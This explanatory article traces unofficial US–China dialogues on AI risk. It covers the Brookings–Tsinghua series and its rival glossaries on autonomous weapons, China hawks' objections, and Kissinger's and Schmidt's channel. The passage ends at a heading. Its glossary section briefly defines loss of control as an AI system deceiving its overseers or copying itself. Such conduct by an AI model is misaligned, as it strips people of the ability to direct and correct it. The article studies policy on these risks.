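# Organizations That Convene US–China AI Safety Dialogues, and How China Hawks View Them

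## What unofficial diplomacy is and why it came to AI

In unofficial diplomacy, people from rival countries meet to discuss problems between their states, and nobody speaks for a government. Since 2019 a few think tanks, nonprofits and retired statesmen have used it to bring American, other Western and Chinese experts together to discuss the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI), which range from weapons that misfire to systems people can no longer control. Each meeting has a convener, the organization that sets the agenda, chooses the participants, raises the money and hosts the event. Conveners believe that such talks make an accident or a war less likely. Some Americans who regard China as an adversary think the talks do little good, and others think they do harm.

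### The three tracks

People who organize or study these talks classify them by who takes part. Track I means formal talks between government officials who represent their states. In May 2024 American and Chinese envoys met in Geneva for their governments' first official dialogue on AI, following an agreement between Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping the previous November.

Track II means unofficial talks between experts, scholars and former officials who cannot commit their governments. At about the time of the Geneva talks, a group of Americans and Chinese met in Thailand to work on standards for testing military AI. Most public information about that meeting comes from DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*, which draws on interviews with two American participants. One was Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general and the first director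 of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center. The other was a former senior official who stayed anonymous.

Track 1.5 dialogues bring together serving officials, who attend in a personal capacity, and outside experts. The United States and China have used this format for nuclear security, as Guest, Aird and Heide noted in *International AI safety dialogues* (2023). Specialists at the United States Institute of Peace (USIP) consider it most valuable when official talks collapse, because policymakers still have a private place to exchange views.

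Meetings do not always fit these labels. The Israeli–Palestinian talks that led to the Oslo Accords of 1993 began as Track II and ended as Track I. The anonymous American in the Thailand group recalled an earlier session at which "a Chinese official" proposed a 75 percent safety level and said, perhaps as a joke, that the remaining risk would mean one dead American. The American may have used "official" loosely, but if the speaker did hold office, that session was closer to Track 1.5 than the Americans' label suggests.

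Track II also differs from a back channel, which is a quiet negotiation between people who carry instructions from their governments. Peter Jones, who wrote one of the standard books on Track II, complained in the magazine Canadian Government Executive that people confuse the two and then suspect secret deals. He thought including the word "diplomacy" in the name had been a mistake.

### From a private meeting to a government's desk

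Officials are wary of ideas from outside the bureaucracy, Jones wrote, partly because such ideas complicate their lives and partly because they fear losing control of an issue. Track II conveners therefore recruit retired senior officials, whom former colleagues still trust and who no longer have to defend a policy. Both Americans who spoke to DefenseScoop joined after leaving government, Shanahan around 2020. Before they flew to Thailand, their team met officials from the Pentagon's policy and emerging-technology offices.

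The meetings usually follow the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it. Because participants have no government instructions, they can propose ideas that no government would yet endorse, and both governments can disown an idea if it goes badly. Officials at a Track 1.5 meeting can similarly float a "trial balloon" and hear objections before the proposal enters the official process.

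In one such exercise, from the series that met in Thailand, participants imagined two countries, Green-Land and Blue-Land. A weapon belonging to one hits a plane and kills the other's pilot, and the weapon's owner blames an algorithm. The group quickly saw that nobody would believe this in a tense moment. A state could show that it had not meant to kill only if it had already worked on safety standards and transparency. According to the anonymous American, the exercise persuaded the Chinese side that broad principles were not enough. The group had already tried to define "autonomous weapons", a term the two sides had been using differently, and it moved on to guidelines for testing military AI, including how a country should investigate an accident before returning a weapon to service.

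Participants then have to take the results home. USIP's specialists call this "transfer", and it happens through confidential briefings, memos and sometimes speeches or articles. The former official would do it less formally and "debrief over a beer" with old colleagues. The American side also planned a second Pentagon meeting after Thailand. The former official could only hope that the same thing happened on the Chinese side.

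Jones found that proposals get furthest at what practitioners call "ripe" moments, when a government is already looking for a new approach. He thought that years of Track II could help bring about such a moment by producing credible people who vouch for the idea. One participant claimed this happened with AI, telling DefenseScoop that the subject would probably not have reached the Biden–Xi summit of November 2023 without Track II. The participant was anonymous and had an interest in the talks being seen as influential.

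Jones also described a weakness in the design, which practitioners call the Autonomy Dilemma. People close to government can get officials to listen to an idea, but they tend to think as the government does. Independent people think more freely, but officials don't know or trust them. A convener has to choose some balance between the two, and no choice avoids both problems.

### Why conveners brought the method to AI

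Conveners and their supporters often cite the Pugwash conferences as a model. In July 1957 twenty-two scientists, four of them Soviet, met in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, to discuss nuclear weapons. The businessman Cyrus Eaton paid for the meeting. Regular conferences followed, and in 1995 Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize. Historians associate it above all with the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, and a reviewer at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy judged the case for its political influence fairly strong. Those closest to the archives are more cautious. Kraft and Sachse (2020), in *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, call influence a "thorny question", because the scientists preferred to settle sensitive matters orally and much of the nuclear record remains secret. As a result, few documents show whether an idea discussed at a conference affected a minister's decision.

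AI entered this tradition by two routes, the first of them military. Around 2018 someone proposed AI as a topic for an existing series of US–China talks, and in July 2026 R. David Edelman looked back, in Brookings' *From Geneva*, on seven years in a Track II dialogue on AI and national security. The second route opened in 2023, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 had spread worry about catastrophe from AI itself. That year the former secretary of state Henry Kissinger discussed AI with Xi in Beijing, and senior scientists from China and the West held the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). The 2025 paper *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* counts both Kissinger's discussion and IDAIS as Track II. Gardels, in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, presented the scientists' dialogues as a response to the same kind of danger that had produced Pugwash.

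Unofficial dialogue was needed because the two countries that lead in AI had no official dialogue on it before Geneva, and relations have stayed bad. In September 2026, as Trump and Xi prepared to meet in Washington, NPR's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026) described a busy, informal network of dialogues at think tanks and universities. At the time, the Trump administration was accusing Chinese companies of stealing from American AI models.

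### The 2023 guide for organizers

On 31 October 2023 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, published the paper by Oliver Guest, Michael Aird and Fynn Heide. The three researchers supported such meetings and wanted to help organizers run them well. They focused on meetings where mostly technical people, at least some from American and some from Chinese institutions, would discuss catastrophic accidents with advanced AI without representing any government. Because there was very little research on AI dialogues, they drew on past meetings such as Pugwash, handbooks on Track II and their own experience. They acknowledged that the handbooks mostly concern violent conflict and that their own experience of safety dialogues was limited.

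They expected the meetings to help more people with influence over AI understand its dangers, and thought they might be a step toward treaties or a global regulator. They thought much of the effect would come from participants talking privately to their own institutions, but still suggested that organizers consider a public readout. They reasoned that if each side believes the other will not take precautions, both may decline to take them. A public text in which Chinese and American experts voice the same worry might weaken that belief.

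Much of their practical advice concerns appearances:

- Take money only from foundations without a strong political colour. American Pugwash scientists ended up refusing Eaton's support, because his friendship with the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had become a liability.
- Invite people with both hawkish and dovish views of the other country, and add participants from third countries, so that the meeting looks less like a contest between two powers.
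- Meet on fairly neutral ground, such as Singapore or Switzerland.
- Keep secret who said what, and perhaps name only some of those who came.

They also advised facilitators to ask participants to set aside broader quarrels, including those about the roles of the United States and China. In a footnote, they called this a difficult trade-off because the quarrels matter. China hawks would put the point more strongly, because they see those quarrels as the main issue.

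Guest and colleagues then listed three ways in which a dialogue could do harm. One was that it could convince people of AI's power more than of its dangers. Arguing that AI might cause a catastrophe implies that it will be powerful, and the researchers had repeatedly seen people hear the warning and become more eager to build it. They recommended focusing on accidents and saying less about military uses, which encourage competitive thinking. This advice suits a meeting of computer scientists better than one of retired generals. The Thailand group did discuss military uses, and its members would say that weapons were the reason to meet.

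A dialogue could also damage the reputations of the people who attend. Observers might see them as consorting with an adversary, and officials might suspect them of conducting foreign policy without permission. The Johnson administration, for example, kept away from Pugwash because it feared opponents would accuse the White House of dealing with communist stooges.

The last danger was that participants might give away knowledge of how to build more powerful systems. Guest and colleagues thought the dialogues added little to this risk, because researchers who want to share a finding can already publish it, and those who don't will keep quiet abroad too. They made an exception for people willing to discuss unpublished work. This exception matters most for employees of the leading AI companies, and the paper suggests that organizers might leave such researchers out when the dialogue does not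 need them.

The researchers worried that a meeting could hurt its participants' reputations, but their list leaves out the objection hawks have pressed hardest, that joint meetings and statements lend outside credibility to the Chinese state's positions.

### China hawks and three positions on talking

China hawks see the Chinese party-state (the Communist Party and the government it runs) as a strategic adversary, and judge contact with it by whether that contact makes it stronger. Kuntz (2024), in *Who's Afraid of the PRC?*, traces the movement to Chinese espionage, the theft of American companies' know-how, pressure in the South China Sea and the dispute over the origins of COVID-19. Republicans in the House of Representatives formed a China Task Force in 2020, and in January 2023 the House set up a select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. AI industry executives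 also took up the theme. Kuntz is a critic and finds the most committed hawks close to paranoid, but she reports that Republicans and Democrats share the basic view, and that in Washington the risk of losing to China seems to outweigh almost any other risk from AI.

A government can be tough on China and still talk to it. The Biden administration tightened export controls on AI chips and also sent envoys to Geneva for talks with China. People who share the hawks' starting point hold at least three positions on such talks.

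People who oppose all talks expect any meeting to give the Chinese side information, time or respectability in return for promises that nobody can check. The American participants concede part of this. The former official who spoke to DefenseScoop assumed that every meeting included someone whose job was to collect information on the Americans, but said the Americans wanted to get their message across anyway.

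Some critics want only official talks. They object that a computer science professor, unlike a diplomat, has no instructions or intelligence briefings and does not answer to an elected government. These critics can welcome the AI safety talks that the two governments agreed on in May 2026. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former officials defended those talks as a source of insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities. They can also welcome the plan for an incident line, which American officials announced before the September summit, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026). Track 1.5 talks are an awkward case for them because officials attend, but in an unofficial capacity.

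**Talks without signed commitments.** On this view, scientists may meet and compare notes as long as they sign nothing that a government could later quote. This would preserve most of the Track II mechanism, which depends on private conversation. It would also remove the public signal that Guest and colleagues hoped a readout would send, so the disagreement is about whether that signal helps American safety more than it helps Chinese diplomacy.

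### How Chinese universities stand to the party-state

Many of the Chinese participants in these dialogues come from universities and research institutes, and the disputes about them are mainly over how independent they are. At a Chinese state university, the Party committee ranks above the president. Party rules of April 2021, quoted in Radio Free Asia's *China's Ruling Party Takes More Direct Control of Colleges, Universities*, require the committee to exercise "comprehensive leadership" over teaching, research and administration and to decide all major issues collectively. NPR found that at least 109 universities adopted their first charters, which affirmed the Party's leadership, between 2013 and 2017, and that some later revisions cut back or deleted the language on academic freedom.

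The Party also fills the top posts. At Tsinghua University in Beijing, which supplies several of the best-known participants, the Organization Department of the Party's Central Committee announced both the new president and the new Party chief, according to Tsinghua University's *New president, Party chief for Tsinghua*. More recently some universities have gone further and merged the president's office with the Party committee, a change that specialists debated in ChinaFile's *What Will Newly Increased Party Control Mean for China's Universities?*

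Research institutes vary in their ties to government. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a leading developer of AI models, receives money from the central and Beijing city governments, and Guest and colleagues call it a quasi-government organization with arguably no American equivalent. They expected Chinese participants in general to have closer ties to their government than American participants, and saw no reason to exclude them for those ties. They did think the ties would limit what some participants could say and should affect how others interpret their statements.

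None of this shows that a given professor repeats an official position. The rules govern institutions, and outsiders can't easily tell how freely a famous scientist can speak at a meeting abroad. The closest comparison is the Cold War. Kraft and Sachse report that the Soviet bloc and China chose their Pugwash scientists for political reliability, briefed them beforehand and questioned them on their return, and that Moscow saw the conferences as a way to advance its interests. The Western organizers knew this but continued because the Soviet scientists' ties to their government gave the organizers a route to the Kremlin. Soviet scientists could reach people in power more easily than Western scientists could, but were much less free to disagree with them.

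## The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University dialogue

In October 2019 the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University began one of the first US–China dialogues on AI, focused on its role in war and national security. Faced with Jones's Autonomy Dilemma, the trade-off between independence from government and influence on it, both conveners favoured people close to government: former defence officials and diplomats, retired officers, and security scholars. By June 2026 the two teams had met fourteen times.

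### Who proposed it

In Brookings' public webinar *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (January 2025), Xiao Qian, deputy director of CISS, gave the Chinese account of how the dialogue began. In July 2019 Tsinghua included a session on AI governance in its World Peace Forum, a security conference. Afterwards Brookings asked Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who chaired CISS, whether the two institutions could hold a dialogue on AI and national security. They held the first round that October.

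Chris Meserole, who helped set up the dialogue while at Brookings, explained the American motive. The AlphaGo program's victories over the best human players of the board game Go had alarmed people well beyond computer science. Politicians in both capitals were talking about an arms race, and the two governments hardly communicated about AI. Meserole feared that each would watch the other's investments, assume the worst and build in response. He also thought that nuclear norms had started between two superpowers and then spread to other countries, so a dialogue between two countries seemed the right way to start.

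Andrew Forrest, an Australian mining billionaire whose Minderoo Foundation helps fund the dialogue, traced the idea to a conversation he had with "a very senior leader", whom he didn't name. These accounts could all be true, but only Xiao's includes a date and a request, and in that account the Americans made the request. A hawk who suspects that Beijing sought the platform would have to explain that.

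### Fourteen rounds

CISS usually posts a notice after a round. Its notices and reports yield the following record.

| Round | When and where | Main business |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Beijing, October 2019; Munich, February 2020 | AI in military systems |
| 3–6 | Online, October 2020 to April 2022 | Definitions, escalation scenarios, testing weapons before use |
| 7 | Between April 2022 and August 2023 | Founding a working group on terminology |
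| 8 | Milan, September 2023 | Terminology, drone swarms, large language models |
| 9 | Munich, February 2024 | The first six glossary terms |
| 10 | Bali, June 2024 | 23 glossary terms, official US–China talks, a crisis simulation |
| 11 | Venice, October 2024 | Catastrophic risk, AI-made disinformation |
| 12 | Munich, February 2025 | 20 more terms, all about risk |
| 13 | Dubai, November 2025 | Ranking AI risks, AI and nuclear weapons |
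| 14 | Munich, February 2026 | Loss of control, misuse by non-state actors |

The teams had met only twice before the pandemic forced them online. Meserole thought they got through it because the participants had already got to know each other at those two meetings and the dinners around them.

In Brookings' April 2024 paper *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, the American side described the venues as "neutral countries". That description is loose, since the first round took place in Beijing and six others in Germany and Italy, both military allies of the United States. Munich has a practical advantage because its annual security conference already brings many of the same people to the city.

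The dialogue began in Donald Trump's first term and continued under Joe Biden, and the teams met again in February 2025, less than a month after Trump returned to office. Official talks were much less frequent. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) found it remarkable that the two governments had gone more than two years without official talks on AI after their Geneva meeting. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams met five times in those two years.

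Xiao said at the webinar that every new set of American sanctions made the next meeting harder. Ryan Hass, who runs the project for Brookings, recalled in the Brookings podcast from Geneva that some meetings seemed to achieve nothing and that progress came in jumps. R. David Edelman, a colleague on the American team, attributed the dialogue's survival to mutual interest and said that the governments do not trust each other.

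### Who takes part

John Allen, a retired Marine general who had commanded NATO forces in Afghanistan, was president of Brookings when the dialogue started and chaired the American side. He was still chair at the sixth round, according to CISS (2022). Colin Kahl, who had been Biden's under secretary of defense for policy, later became head of the American delegation. He spoke at the Milan round within months of leaving the Pentagon job.

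Hass handled China at the White House under Barack Obama, and Edelman says he more or less ran Xi Jinping's 2015 state visit. Edelman, now at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, also worked in government and spent years on a United Nations group of governmental experts on cybersecurity. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution designs the war games.

Fu Ying was Allen's counterpart on the Chinese side. Xiao, Chen Qi, Sun Chenghao and Dong Ting of CISS do much of the regular work, and Da Wei, the center's director, spoke in Dubai. CISS named Zhu Qichao as the Chinese project lead in 2021. Zhu works at the National University of Defense Technology, which belongs to the Chinese military. Two retired senior colonels, Xu Weidi and Zhang Ling, came from China's National Defense University.

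These careers distinguish the channel from the scientists' dialogues. Kahl knows how the Pentagon decides to buy a weapon and who has to sign the order, while a computer scientist can explain how a model might escape its operators. The disadvantage is that such careers make it harder to tell whether the dialogue is unofficial. Zhu works at a military university, as did Jackie Kerr, a research fellow at the Pentagon's National Defense University, when she moderated a session in Bali (CISS, 2024). Both conveners call the dialogue Track II, but someone who counts the staff of military universities as officials would call it Track 1.5.

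AI companies have also taken part in the dialogue. Michael Sellitto, head of geopolitics and security at Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, moderated a session in Milan and spoke at two in Bali. Sellitto works on policy, so his participation presumably carried less risk of the leaks of unpublished work that Guest and colleagues warned about.

The full list of members is not public. CISS's *China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Interim Report* (2024) named seventeen people on the Chinese team and mentioned "a few important team members who prefer not to be identified." Zhu, who had led the Chinese side at several rounds, was not among the seventeen that April. By August his name had reappeared, among those who wrote the Chinese glossary. Hawks who ask whom the Americans were really talking to can fairly point to these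 omissions.

### Who pays

The dialogue became public in December 2020. *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI* (Fu and Allen, 2020) listed two organizers besides Brookings and Tsinghua: the Berggruen Institute, a think tank founded by the investor Nicolas Berggruen, and Forrest's Minderoo Foundation. The article ran in Noema, the Berggruen Institute's magazine. In April 2024 Brookings still credited the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation with funding the dialogue.

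Since then only Minderoo has been credited with support. CISS thanked it alone for the Bali round in June 2024. At the webinar the following January, Kahl said the dialogue would not be possible without Minderoo's support and didn't mention Berggruen. CISS named no funder in its notices about Dubai and the 2026 Munich round. That is weak evidence of a change in funding, because CISS (2024) named none for Venice either, and Kahl thanked Minderoo three months later. Berggruen has probably stepped back, but nobody has announced it.

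Because private foundations fund the talks, Brookings avoids the charge that either government is buying them, but this funding raises smaller questions. Forrest made his fortune in iron ore, which goes mostly to Chinese steel mills, so he has a commercial reason to want calm relations. He also promoted a cause at the webinar, arguing under the slogan "no harm to citizens" that AI should let armies target the people who order wars and spare civilians. Before handing over to him, Kahl reminded the audience that speakers gave only their own views.

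CISS also works directly for the Chinese government. Its description of the AI project mentions research commissioned by the ministries of foreign affairs, science and technology, and finance. An organizer would see that work as a way for ideas from the dialogue to reach officials, while a hawk would see it as evidence that the Chinese convener serves the government as a client.

### Memos and war games

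The teams published nothing for the first year or so. Meserole said they agreed to this so that people could speak without worrying about an audience. Fu and Allen described the talks in print fourteen months after the first meeting, though Meserole remembered the quiet period as lasting a few years.

Before the early rounds, each side wrote memos for the other. Meserole thought the most useful ones were about how AI systems fail, because a competent memo from the other side removes an excuse for skipping safeguards on weapons. Guest and colleagues made much the same case for a public readout, but these memos were exchanged in private. Meserole's evidence that the memos had this effect is his own impression of the people in the room.

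The teams then moved to hypothetical cases. Schneider recalled worrying that a case about AI and nuclear weapons in the first batch might be too much, but people were willing to discuss it. She wrote the cases so that either country could have caused the accident. In the fifth round, the teams worked through five imagined escalations involving autonomous systems. When they met in person again, they moved from discussing cases to playing games, with Chinese and Americans on the same team.

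The Americans wrote some of the scenarios and the Chinese wrote others. Schneider found the differences informative because each side chose the dangers it feared most. Lu Chuanying, a Shanghai cyberspace scholar who took part, recalled that nobody wanted events to slip out of control and that almost everyone kept insisting on a human in the loop. This is reassuring, but the participants were experts who had volunteered for a dialogue on avoiding war, and commanders may behave differently.

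### Two glossaries, and two terms

The dialogue's most tangible product is a glossary. Early on, the participants found they were using the same words for different things, and the seventh round set up a working group to address this. According to CISS, the Chinese proposed 64 terms and the Americans 42. In September 2023 the group discussed the 25 terms on both lists and planned a joint glossary (CISS, 2023). Xiao said they were encouraged by the example of the five recognized nuclear powers, which published a joint glossary of nuclear terms in 2022 after ten years of difficult discussion.

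On 30 August 2024, the American team published Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) and the Chinese team published CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024). Brookings presented the separate documents as a choice. Each team collected definitions, where possible from its own government's documents, and set them out for comparison rather than looking for wording weak enough for both to accept.

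The Americans took their definition of an autonomous weapon from Pentagon Directive 3000.09, which describes one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator." A weapon still counts if a supervisor is watching and can override it. The definition is broad and based on what the weapon does, and it doesn't address whether anyone should build one.

The Chinese drew on a working paper that Beijing had submitted to United Nations talks in 2022. It divides these weapons into "unacceptable" ones, which states should ban, and "acceptable" ones, which they should regulate. An unacceptable weapon has five features:

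- It carries enough force to kill.
- No human intervenes or has control at any point in the mission.
- Nobody can stop it once it is activated.
- It kills regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
- It learns and extends its own functions beyond what people predicted.

An acceptable weapon stays under human control, allows a person to step in at any time and respects the laws of war.

The Americans would call a drone an autonomous weapon if it circles over a battlefield and picks out and attacks radar stations by itself, even if an operator can call it back. On the Chinese test, this drone is not unacceptable, because the operator can stop it and it doesn't attack indiscriminately. If jamming cuts the radio link and the drone carries on attacking only radar stations, it no longer fits the acceptable class, because nobody can intervene. It also doesn't meet all five conditions for a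 ban, because it isn't indiscriminate and may not learn anything during the mission. The two Chinese categories therefore leave out a weapon that any army facing jammers would want.

Negotiators who had not read both definitions could badly misunderstand each other. When a Chinese diplomat supports a ban on unacceptable autonomous weapons, an American may hear an offer to give up everything in the Pentagon's category. The offer covers only weapons that nobody can switch off and that kill at random, which few commanders would want. The Chinese entry includes a warning that general bans could undermine countries' legitimate defence. A Chinese listener could likewise mistake American reluctance to accept a ban for support for those uncontrollable weapons.

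People who want limits on autonomous weapons often use the phrase "meaningful human control." The American team borrowed its definition from a primer by the American analysts Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre. Under this definition, operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon, they know enough about the target and the context to be sure that the attack is lawful, and designers have tested the weapon and trained its operators properly. Operators and designers can do much of this before launch.

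The Chinese team first noted that the phrase "is not an official military term" and comes from scholars. The team understood it to mean that a human confirms at the critical points of a mission, including just before the strike. Read literally, the Chinese version is stricter than the American one, since it would forbid a weapon to choose its target and fire with no further check. But because of the team's disclaimer, it doesn't bind the Chinese military. The American definition doesn't bind the Pentagon either, whose own rule calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and doesn't mention meaningful control.

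The American team could quote published Pentagon directives and dictionaries for most entries. The Chinese team cited a 2011 military dictionary, national technical standards, textbooks and the United Nations paper, and compiled its definition of "intelligent weapons" from twenty years of Chinese scholarship. Schneider said at the webinar that the United States had already published policies on military AI, while the American team was still waiting for comparable documents from China. The scholars in the dialogue cannot close this gap themselves, because the documents would have to come from the Chinese military.

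Dong Ting, who joined the project through the terminology group, defended the exercise on other grounds. She said it was "about understanding why we define things differently," according to the clean version of her words in *Dialogue turns spotlight on human-centered AI use* (Xu, 2025). The article appeared in China Daily, a state newspaper, and presented the result as a "shared glossary".

### From weapons to runaway AI

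The teams have kept adding terms, and the additions have less and less to do with weapons. CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025) records that they exchanged 20 terms about risk at the twelfth round and that each side defined nine of them. The American list now defines a catastrophic risk as one that would permanently harm at least a fifth of a nation's population or make at least half of its infrastructure or livable land unusable. It defines an existential risk as the same harm on a world scale, a much lower threshold than human extinction, which is what many writers mean by the term.

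The most recent meetings have discussed "loss of control." CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* (2025) reports that it came up in Dubai, and CISS (2026) lists it first among the subjects of the next round, in Munich. The American definition is a situation in which people cannot direct or oversee an AI system, for example because it deceives them or copies itself.

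The participants disagreed about how close artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, meaning AI that equals or exceeds human thinking in all areas. Hass said his Chinese colleagues seemed more sceptical about it. Dong attributed this partly to a Chinese philosophical habit of seeing intelligence as endless learning from experience, and partly to Chinese start-ups' need to earn money quickly. Lu doubted that the current technology leads to AGI. Xiao added that Chinese scientists argue fiercely about this among themselves, which suggests that Dong's cultural explanation is too simple. Schneider thought the disagreement mattered less than it seemed, because the danger starts when leaders believe a system is good enough to make decisions for them.

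### Two accounts of nine rounds

Brookings published a paper on the first nine rounds on 5 April 2024, and CISS published its own report a day later, a few weeks before the official talks in Geneva. The two accounts match in outline, including on the need for a glossary and the hope that governments would take over, but they differ on what the experts had agreed.

Brookings reported that participants agreed on three substantive points. AI weapons should comply with international law, especially the duties to spare civilians and avoid disproportionate harm. Humans should have appropriate oversight or control of such weapons. Humans must also make the final decision to use nuclear weapons, a principle that Biden and Xi endorsed that November.

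CISS claimed "significant consensus and progress" but described a vaguer agreement. Its experts agreed that AI is unpredictable and can be biased, and that hackers or terrorists might misuse it. They also agreed to set up working groups on terms and scenarios. The report does not mention nuclear weapons. Perhaps CISS didn't want to announce an agreement on nuclear command before the Chinese government had made one. That would fit Guest and colleagues' expectation that Chinese participants would be less free to speak.

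Tsinghua's CISS claimed more for the glossary than Brookings did. CISS wrote of "25 terms achieving joint interpretation", the same number as the entries that had only appeared on both lists the previous September. Brookings said that the teams had not tried to write shared definitions, and the two glossaries support its account.

Brookings and CISS also gave governments different advice. Brookings wanted officials to discuss military AI directly, along with attacks on hospitals, dams and power grids, help with making pathogens, and faked videos of political leaders. It also told Washington to work with allies in parallel and mentioned that the United States had a "notable lead". CISS asked both countries to develop the technology cautiously.

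Two months earlier, in *Getting Along in the Complex World of AI*, Sun and Liu (2024) had proposed that official talks start with terminology, policy positions, talent training and global governance, and build up from there. The two CISS researchers also argued that the countries' AI industries complement each other, with China stronger in data and the United States in computing power and algorithms. Hawks who support chip controls would read that as a request for the computing power the controls are meant to withhold.

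### What the Chinese team proposed in 2026

After Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to restart official talks, five members of the Chinese team published essays together in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). The most concrete proposal comes from Qi Haotian of Peking University, who wants a hotline for accidents involving military AI. Officials would use it only to find out whether an alarming event is real, contained, faked or spreading, not to argue about blame. They would agree beforehand on what to send, such as the time of the event, the sector affected, how sure they are about who caused it, and what they are doing to contain it.

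Dong applied the same idea to faked videos, suggesting that governments get a few hours to check a video with each other before reacting in public. She cited the Cuban missile crisis, when one message from Khrushchev to Kennedy took close to twelve hours to receive and decode. She also wants labels showing where content came from to remain intact when the content crosses the border. Her third suggestion is that each country publish more authoritative material in machine-readable form, so that chatbots have credible sources on US–China questions. Hawks will like this one least, because in China the state decides what counts as authoritative.

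Sun wants Britain, France and Russia to accept human control of nuclear weapons too. He thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic, and proposes examining each step in the chain of decisions to settle where AI must be excluded. On other military matters, he advises building on agreed principles and not rushing into substantive talks, which is roughly the opposite of what Brookings urged in 2024. Lu compared the American and Chinese routes to AGI and found neither superior.

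Xiao's essay is the most political of the five. She asks for more expert dialogue and joint discussion of safety tests. She also tells Washington to change its "mindset" of treating China only as a rival, but makes no comparable request of Beijing. In September she was more even-handed, noting that Beijing had yet to publicly set out a clear agenda for the new talks, which left the Americans to shape them. This was mild but open criticism of Beijing by a Chinese convener.

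The two sides had come closer on substance by then. Edelman and Xiao both put misuse by non-state actors, through cyberattacks or biological weapons, near the top of what the governments could usefully discuss. Xiao also wrote that governments should avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a meeting, to give official talks a chance. Brookings had not suggested this in its 2024 paper. A diplomat might see it as ordinary courtesy, but to a hawk it confirms the suspicion that Beijing wants the United States to give up its freedom to tighten export controls in return for China's attendance.

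## Henry Kissinger, Eric Schmidt and the former statesmen's channel

The Brookings and Tsinghua teams relied mostly on people who had recently held office. Henry Kissinger had left office in January 1977, but China's leaders still received him, and in the last year of his life he used that access to press for talks on AI. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, tutored him on AI, and the two wrote a book about it, *Genesis*, with Craig Mundie, who once ran research and strategy at Microsoft.

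Kissinger died on 29 November 2023. Documents from the time record some of what he did that year, and the rest comes from people's later recollections.

### Kissinger's last year

In November 2022 Kissinger, then 99, told a forum at Washington National Cathedral that AI was the new frontier of arms control. If the leading powers found no way to limit it, he said, "it is simply a mad race for some catastrophe," according to Ignatius in *Why Artificial Intelligence is Now a Primary Concern for Henry Kissinger*. Kissinger was also running a seminar on limiting AI with the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison. In *How Henry Kissinger Shaped My Life*, Allison (2023) recalled that for two years they had asked a small group whether anyone could constrain AI's most catastrophic uses. Allison named five members, all from the technology industry: Schmidt, Mundie, Mustafa Suleyman, Reid Hoffman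 and James Manyika. He named nobody from China, so the seminar was probably a place to work out a position rather than a channel to Beijing.

Kissinger visited Beijing in July 2023, two months after turning 100. He met the defense minister, Li Shangfu, who was under US sanctions and had recently declined to meet the US defense secretary, according to Radio Free Asia's *Kissinger meets China's top diplomat as Kerry wraps up climate talks*. He also met Wang Yi, China's top diplomat, and the state newspaper Global Times reported that the two "exchanged views on artificial intelligence and the Ukraine crisis." On 20 July he met Xi Jinping. The official account, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Xi Jinping Meets with Former U.S. Secretary of State Henry A. Kissinger* (2023), covers their shared history and the one-China principle but does not mention AI.

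Later writing, including the 2025 paper on promising topics for US–China dialogue, treats Kissinger's discussion of AI with Xi as fact. Chinese readouts leave a lot out, so the two may have discussed it, but the account of their meeting doesn't support the claim. The half sentence about Wang Yi is firmer evidence that Kissinger raised AI on the trip.

On 11 October Wang Jisi, a scholar of international relations at Peking University, visited Kissinger in New York. In a tribute that Peking University republished, Wang recalled that Kissinger wanted governments and private institutions in both countries to hold talks and do joint research on AI risks, and offered to coordinate the American side of the unofficial work. *Prof. Wang Jisi Meets with Dr. Henry Kissinger* (Hu, 2023), a notice of the visit, lists the topics as US–China relations, the Middle East "and other issues". The account of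 the offer therefore rests on Wang's memory of a meeting about seven weeks before Kissinger died.

Two days after that conversation, Foreign Affairs published an article by Kissinger and Allison urging Joe Biden and Xi to meet and discuss AI arms control. Allison wrote that the presidents' agreement that November to start official talks gave Kissinger "some satisfaction", but Kissinger died before the talks began.

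### The group that came after him

In *Mapping AI's Rapid Advance*, a 2024 interview in Noema, Gardels said that Schmidt had gone with Kissinger on Kissinger's last trip to Beijing to set up a standing high-level group on AI. Schmidt didn't say whether he had gone, but he confirmed that Kissinger had wanted Xi's agreement to such a group, and said that "subsequent meetings" had taken place and would continue. He described his own part as Track II, but didn't name a host or any other participants.

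A Chinese organization has since described a dialogue that looks very similar. The Chinese People's Institute of Foreign Affairs (CPIFA), a body close to the foreign ministry that has long hosted retired foreign politicians, runs a "China-U.S. AI Track Two Dialogue". CPIFA's *The Second Meeting of the China-U.S. AI Track Two Dialogue Held Successfully* (2024) reports a video meeting on 7 August 2024. CPIFA's *The Third Meeting of the China-U.S. AI Track Two Dialogue Held Successfully* (2025) reports another on 28 February 2025, about current risks in governing AI. Mundie and Larry Summers, the former Treasury secretary, co-chaired the American side both times.

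Neither notice mentions Kissinger or Schmidt, so the connection is an inference. Mundie's role makes it fairly safe, since he had sat in Kissinger's seminar and written a book with both men. The dates also fit Schmidt's remark.

### The argument for AI arms control

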